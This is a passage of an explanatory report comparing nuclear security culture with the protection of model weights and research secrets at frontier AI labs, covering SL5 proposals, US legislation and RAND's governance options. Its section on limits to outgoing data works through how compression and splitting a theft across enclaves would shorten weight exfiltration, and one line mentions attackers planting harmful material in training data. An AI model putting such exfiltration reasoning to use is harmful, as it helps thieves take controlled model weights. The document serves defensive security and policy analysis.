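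The draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Experts are unsure whether even this would stop the most capable states. If not, labs would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, and they might be unable to train one model across several sites.

Labs also have to bring in training data from outside, and attackers may have planted harmful material in it. Nobody can yet reliably detect what a skilled attacker has planted. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues ask how much assurance this gives compared with a government inspection. Practical trials may help settle some of these questions. The Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a training programme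 for AI safety researchers.

### Where the labs stand

Two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are well below SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 4 December, relays an estimate from two people familiar with the matter that both companies are at or just below SL3. That level is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers who work for a government. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Stealing a company's best model is harder than breaking into its systems, but a state would have far more people and money than Hacktron.

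Anthropic's policies show how a lab's security target can change. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with a new set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The ASL-3 security measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. They did not have to stop states that singled out Anthropic for a sophisticated attack, or insiders, like the infrastructure engineer in the previous section, who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request it.

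Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. It had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments, including a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the ASL-3 measures continue and that Anthropic must now guard against insiders too. He adds that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Including the chief executive fits the IAEA's advice against exempting senior people. But Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone, and SL4 would not stop a state's top-priority operation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),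 which took effect in July, still has a separate section for recommendations to the industry.

In late November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, partly to improve security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

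Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0, the lowest level on its own security scale of 0 to 4. In 2025 the company adopted levels aligned with RAND's. Its highest recommendation was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research.

### Counting what leaves

Nuclear sites measure their uranium and plutonium at intervals and compare the results with their accounts, so a large enough theft leaves a gap. An AI lab cannot adopt this safeguard directly, because copying model weights leaves the original in place and a check of the files would find nothing missing. The lab has to measure the data leaving its systems instead.

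Anthropic introduced early limits on outgoing data as part of ASL-3, and Thiergart and colleagues make such limits the last line of defence at SL5. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, even if attackers have taken over the software inside undetected. The time a theft takes is the size of the model divided by the cap. For an illustrative model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, that is 1,000 days, by which time the stolen model would be nearly three years out of date.

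A thief could shorten the theft by compressing the weights. If compression shrinks them to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, the theft takes 250 days. If ten enclaves also hold the same model and the thief takes a different tenth from each, it takes 25 days. The lab therefore needs a limit for all its enclaves together, as well as one for each. In practice the theft would take longer, because the thief would have to share the allowance with legitimate traffic or crowd it out. If the thief crowds it out, the system stops delivering results, and somebody should notice.

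A uranium store can stay locked for months, but weights earn money only while they are running and sending out answers, which the cap limits. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of English. Under the cap in the example, a model could send a thousand words a day to about 170,000 customers, far fewer than a popular chatbot has. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid this problem by designing for a lab that uses its best models for its own research, and they allow no outside connections. A lab therefore can't sell access to a model over the internet while keeping that model under SL5 as they describe it.

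Anything too big for the cap has to leave the enclave on an encrypted drive. This makes the nuclear comparison closer again because a drive, like nuclear material, is a physical object that the lab can number, seal, sign out and count back in. The lab then depends on couriers and guards to follow these procedures properly, even when the work is dull.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

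A limit on outgoing data does little to protect research ideas, because a new training method might fit on a single page that an employee can memorise. Aschenbrenner thought such secrets needed strong protection years before weights did, because stealing them could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

A later RAND report extends the approach of *Securing AI Model Weights* to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A lab can guard its weights in a few places, but insights are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Like the earlier report, it defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker, but it offers them as a way to assess protection and does not prescribe measures.

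Habits probably matter more than locks for keeping ideas secret. Whether an idea gets out depends on what people write in group chats, whom they invite to meetings, what they tell former colleagues, and whether they tell anyone when a stranger offers them a suspiciously well-paid consulting job. The IAEA's "need to know" rule fits this problem well. Aschenbrenner guessed that only a few dozen people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need to know the general idea.

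He also gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets without military guards, even though people at these firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that culture is the reason. Such firms also pay extremely well and often bar people who leave from working for a rival for months, so a lab that copied only their discretion might not keep its secrets as well.

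The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even an AI lab as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. If he is right, good security habits can delay the spread of an idea but not stop it, though a delay may still be worthwhile in a field where a few months' lead is valuable. Hatz also reports that Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations. A researcher who can't discuss a method with another team may repeat that team's mistakes or fail to notice that the method is dangerous.

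### Is AI too different from uranium?

Critics often reject nuclear comparisons altogether. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do most AI research, and software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz found these objections throughout the literature. They are strong objections to a non-proliferation regime for AI, in which inspectors would have to verify what every country was doing.

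These objections are weaker against borrowing security practices from a nuclear site. A lab can teach its staff to investigate every alarm without a treaty or any agreement about which uses of AI are peaceful. The practice makes sense as long as the lab has something a hostile state would want to steal. The limits of peaceful use were also less clear in the nuclear case than the objection suggests. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended, and that states had to negotiate the line.

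The general usefulness of AI makes site security more expensive because customers everywhere want to use the models. A lab that guarded every model as strictly as plutonium would soon have no business, so it has to decide which ones need the strictest protection. The SL5 draft leaves this decision to each lab, and a lab under commercial pressure has a reason to select few models.

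## Can competing AI companies adopt such a culture, and who would check it?

The IAEA's model assumes that a government oversees every nuclear site. The government sets the design basis threat, licenses the operator, helps vet the staff and sends inspectors. Many regulators can also fine a careless operator or close its plant, as Dewey, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) note in *Reconceptualising Nuclear Security as a Business Enabler*. These penalties give managers a reason to maintain security even if they doubt that anyone will attack. In the 2000s, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined operators $65,000 and $135,000 after guards fell asleep on duty.

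Managers at AI labs have much less to fear from a regulator than managers at nuclear sites do. The table compares the state's role at a nuclear site with current US arrangements for AI labs, and shows what the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would change.

| The state's role at a nuclear site | AI labs in the US now | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the attackers to plan for | Each lab decides for itself | An official sets minimum requirements for labs' published safety frameworks |
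| Licenses the operator | No licence | Large developers register, and the largest must hire a licensed assessor |
| Helps vet staff | Agencies can help willing labs | Nothing new |
| Inspects and punishes | Voluntary cyber reviews | Yearly outside audits, and fines |

### What the law would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Every year it would hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework. It would also have to report any unauthorised access to the weights.

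The auditor would compare a lab's conduct with the lab's own promises, so the audit's value would depend on the minimum requirements, which a new under secretary of commerce would write. If those requirements only made a lab describe its cybersecurity, the lab could promise little and still pass. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a model worth stealing could fall below the threshold.

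A nuclear regulator can shut a plant for poor security. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could halt work on a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Weak security would more often lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill's top tier begins at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so one violation could cost a company at that threshold more than a fifth of its daily revenue. The same fine would be less than 1 per cent of daily revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year.

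By September the House had only referred the bill to committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

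California has a frontier-safety law, SB 53, and companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws this clause is meant to affect, so the bill could replace some state oversight as well as add federal oversight.

### RAND's four options

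Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines how the United States could get AI developers to improve their security. It draws on a review of how other industries enforce security rules, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and on 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

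They describe four options. Congress could create a regulator that sets requirements, inspects labs, interviews their staff and has government hackers test their defences. Federal agencies could buy only from developers that pass an independent assessment. The industry could set up a consortium to certify companies that choose to join. Or companies could continue to regulate themselves, with government help in areas such as intelligence and staff vetting.

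| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced by government | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The United States has taken a step towards approval for federal use. Congress's defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, and to build it into its rules for contractors (Ferraro, *CMMC for AI?*). A lab that doesn't want Pentagon contracts can ignore these rules. RAND researchers expect that very strict requirements would put some developers off federal work, which limits how much the government can demand this way.

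Industry-led certification rates medium-low on security because a consortium has to persuade companies to join. Strict standards would drive some away, so the consortium would be tempted to weaken them. It could embarrass members by publishing their failures, but the risk of this would also discourage companies from joining. Developers' knowledge of their own systems keeps the rating from being lower, since they might find cheaper, more effective protections than a government would.

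For years, an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation ran voluntary standards for the power grid, but some companies did not fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI companies could also start with a voluntary scheme, but they would do well to ask for enforcement before a major security failure.

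RAND's examples also show why someone outside the company has to check its security. The Pentagon once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Inspecting AI labs should be easier than inspecting most industries because there are so few labs. By contrast, the US health department once had just 60 investigators to enforce data rules on more than a million organisations.

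The ratings are the authors' judgements. Little public data exists on how well companies under these regimes protect themselves, and the authors spoke to relatively few current AI lab employees. Still, the ranking seems plausible because it mostly follows how hard each option would make it for a company to opt out.

### Can an inspector check a culture?

Strict rules may harm security culture. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies under government-led rules may develop a "checklist mentality" and do only the minimum. They think an industry scheme might do better here because developers would see the standards as their own. A government may therefore have to choose between making rules binding on every lab and getting labs to believe in them.

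British nuclear regulation offers a partial solution. Since 2017 the UK's nuclear regulator has expected operators to decide which security measures are proportionate and justify them, though it can still order improvements. Dewey and colleagues found early hints that this approach draws senior managers, scientists and technical staff into discussions about security, but detailed studies haven't yet tested the idea. The approach also demands a lot of the regulator, which has to judge whether an operator's reasoning is sound.

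WINS's guide to security culture suggests that a regulator could require each site's director to sign off on a programme for assessing and strengthening the culture, and to report regularly on its progress. The site and the regulator would develop the programme together, because managers may not take one seriously if it is imposed on them.

An AI regulator could do the same, but it shouldn't set a pass mark for the staff survey. Managers who could lose money over a low score would soon let their staff know which answers they wanted. It would be safer to check whether the lab carried out the assessment, what problems it found and what it did about them, and to look more closely at any lab that reported no problems.

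### WINS and the Frontier Model Forum

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), based in Vienna, supports voluntary efforts to improve nuclear security. Its guides turn broad principles into steps that managers can take, and the one on security culture includes a staff survey and a five-level scale for rating an organisation's approach. WINS also promotes professional certification for people in key security roles. An AI lab could have its own security staff certified in a similar way, but a certificate shows only what a person has learned, and their employer may still ignore their advice.

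WINS cannot inspect or punish sites. This matters less in the nuclear industry because regulators do both. WINS's guide recommends that regulators and their governments also require culture programmes, brief site managers on the threats, and keep a database of security incidents from which every site can learn. A "WINS for AI" would have no such regulator behind it. It could help labs that already wanted to improve, but would have little power over the rest.

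The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on security recommends several measures that nuclear sites use against insiders, including a two-person rule for critical tasks. It also recommends training that makes colleagues more accountable to one another, which is similar to the IAEA's idea of vigilance. But the brief treats independent audits as useful "even when not required" and warns that its advice may not suit every firm. It leaves each company to decide how much to follow.

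The Forum has also worked with nuclear security specialists. In 2025 it funded workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. The workshops did not cover how labs protect their own model weights. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) suggests that AI would mainly speed up existing kinds of attack, for example by piecing together public information about a site. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), the AI and nuclear security communities had previously had little contact. The Forum could now ask the same specialists how a nuclear site gets its staff to report a colleague.

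### Competition and antitrust

The IAEA wants security to override operations when necessary. WINS's guide is milder and tells senior managers to emphasise that safety, security and operations are equally important. Even that is ambitious, since Dewey and colleagues report that the nuclear industry often regards security as a burden and that security staff struggle to get adequate budgets. AI labs, whose competitors release new models every few months, face the same temptation to see it that way.

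Nuclear operators have a financial reason to prevent sabotage. The 2014 sabotage at Doel cost the operator around €160 million in lost income, plus €30 million in repairs. An AI lab whose model weights are stolen can keep selling its model. It may lose its lead over a rival, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital or a power grid, other people will bear most of the damage. A lab that considers only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security.

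AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies, argues that a company that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive because such strong security slows development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed for this problem in their policies. Under its policy, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that its own remained stronger and the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its policy might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

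AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, even if it wants to. Suppose two labs would each accept a month's delay to fix their security if the other did too. If neither can check the other's security, each has reason to suspect that the other is neglecting it, and both may carry on without the fixes. An inspector both trusted could solve this, so inspection would help careful labs as well as restrain careless ones.

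Labs could also agree on standards among themselves, but antitrust law makes them cautious. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

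Publishing joint advice on passwords or access rules is presumably much less risky than agreeing not to train any new models until every lab reaches SL4. Such a pact might improve security more, but it would also restrict what competitors produce. If a law set the same requirement for everyone, the companies would not need a pact.

Anthropic's six-week delay of the large initial training run for its next model is evidence that a lab may put security first even while its rivals keep developing their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But smaller-scale research continues, and six weeks is short compared with the years of preparation that SL5 requires.

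A delay that a chief executive plans and announces is also easier than the everyday decisions the IAEA has in mind. An engineer might notice an unexplained login to the weight storage two days before a launch. In a strong security culture, she would report it at once, and her manager would hold the launch if the security team needed more time. Most of the IAEA's other habits cost little, and Dewey and colleagues observe that building a security culture is cheap compared with buying security equipment. A lab can investigate alarms and stop senior staff from skipping checks without falling noticeably behind its rivals, but an alarm that threatened a launch date would test its culture.

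### Secrecy and speaking up

Stricter secrecy can make it riskier for employees to raise concerns. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

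Part of the dispute concerns METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

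The public facts do not settle who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and even a well-meaning employee can pass on something that helps an attacker. But the IAEA wants staff to report concerns without fear of retaliation and to be able to take them to the regulator. A nuclear regulator is an official body with the authority to receive secrets, whereas METR is a private organisation, and what a lab's employees may tell it depends largely on the lab.

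Labs could prevent some of these disputes by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator, through which channel, and who decides in doubtful cases. This would also protect the company's secrets, since staff with a safe channel have less reason to share information outside it. It would not help an employee whose complaint is about the managers who run the channel.

Employees need a way to report problems outside the company. The regulator in RAND's strictest option would take confidential reports from lab employees about missing controls or falsified records, and the law would ban retaliation against employees who report. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), with a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such section.
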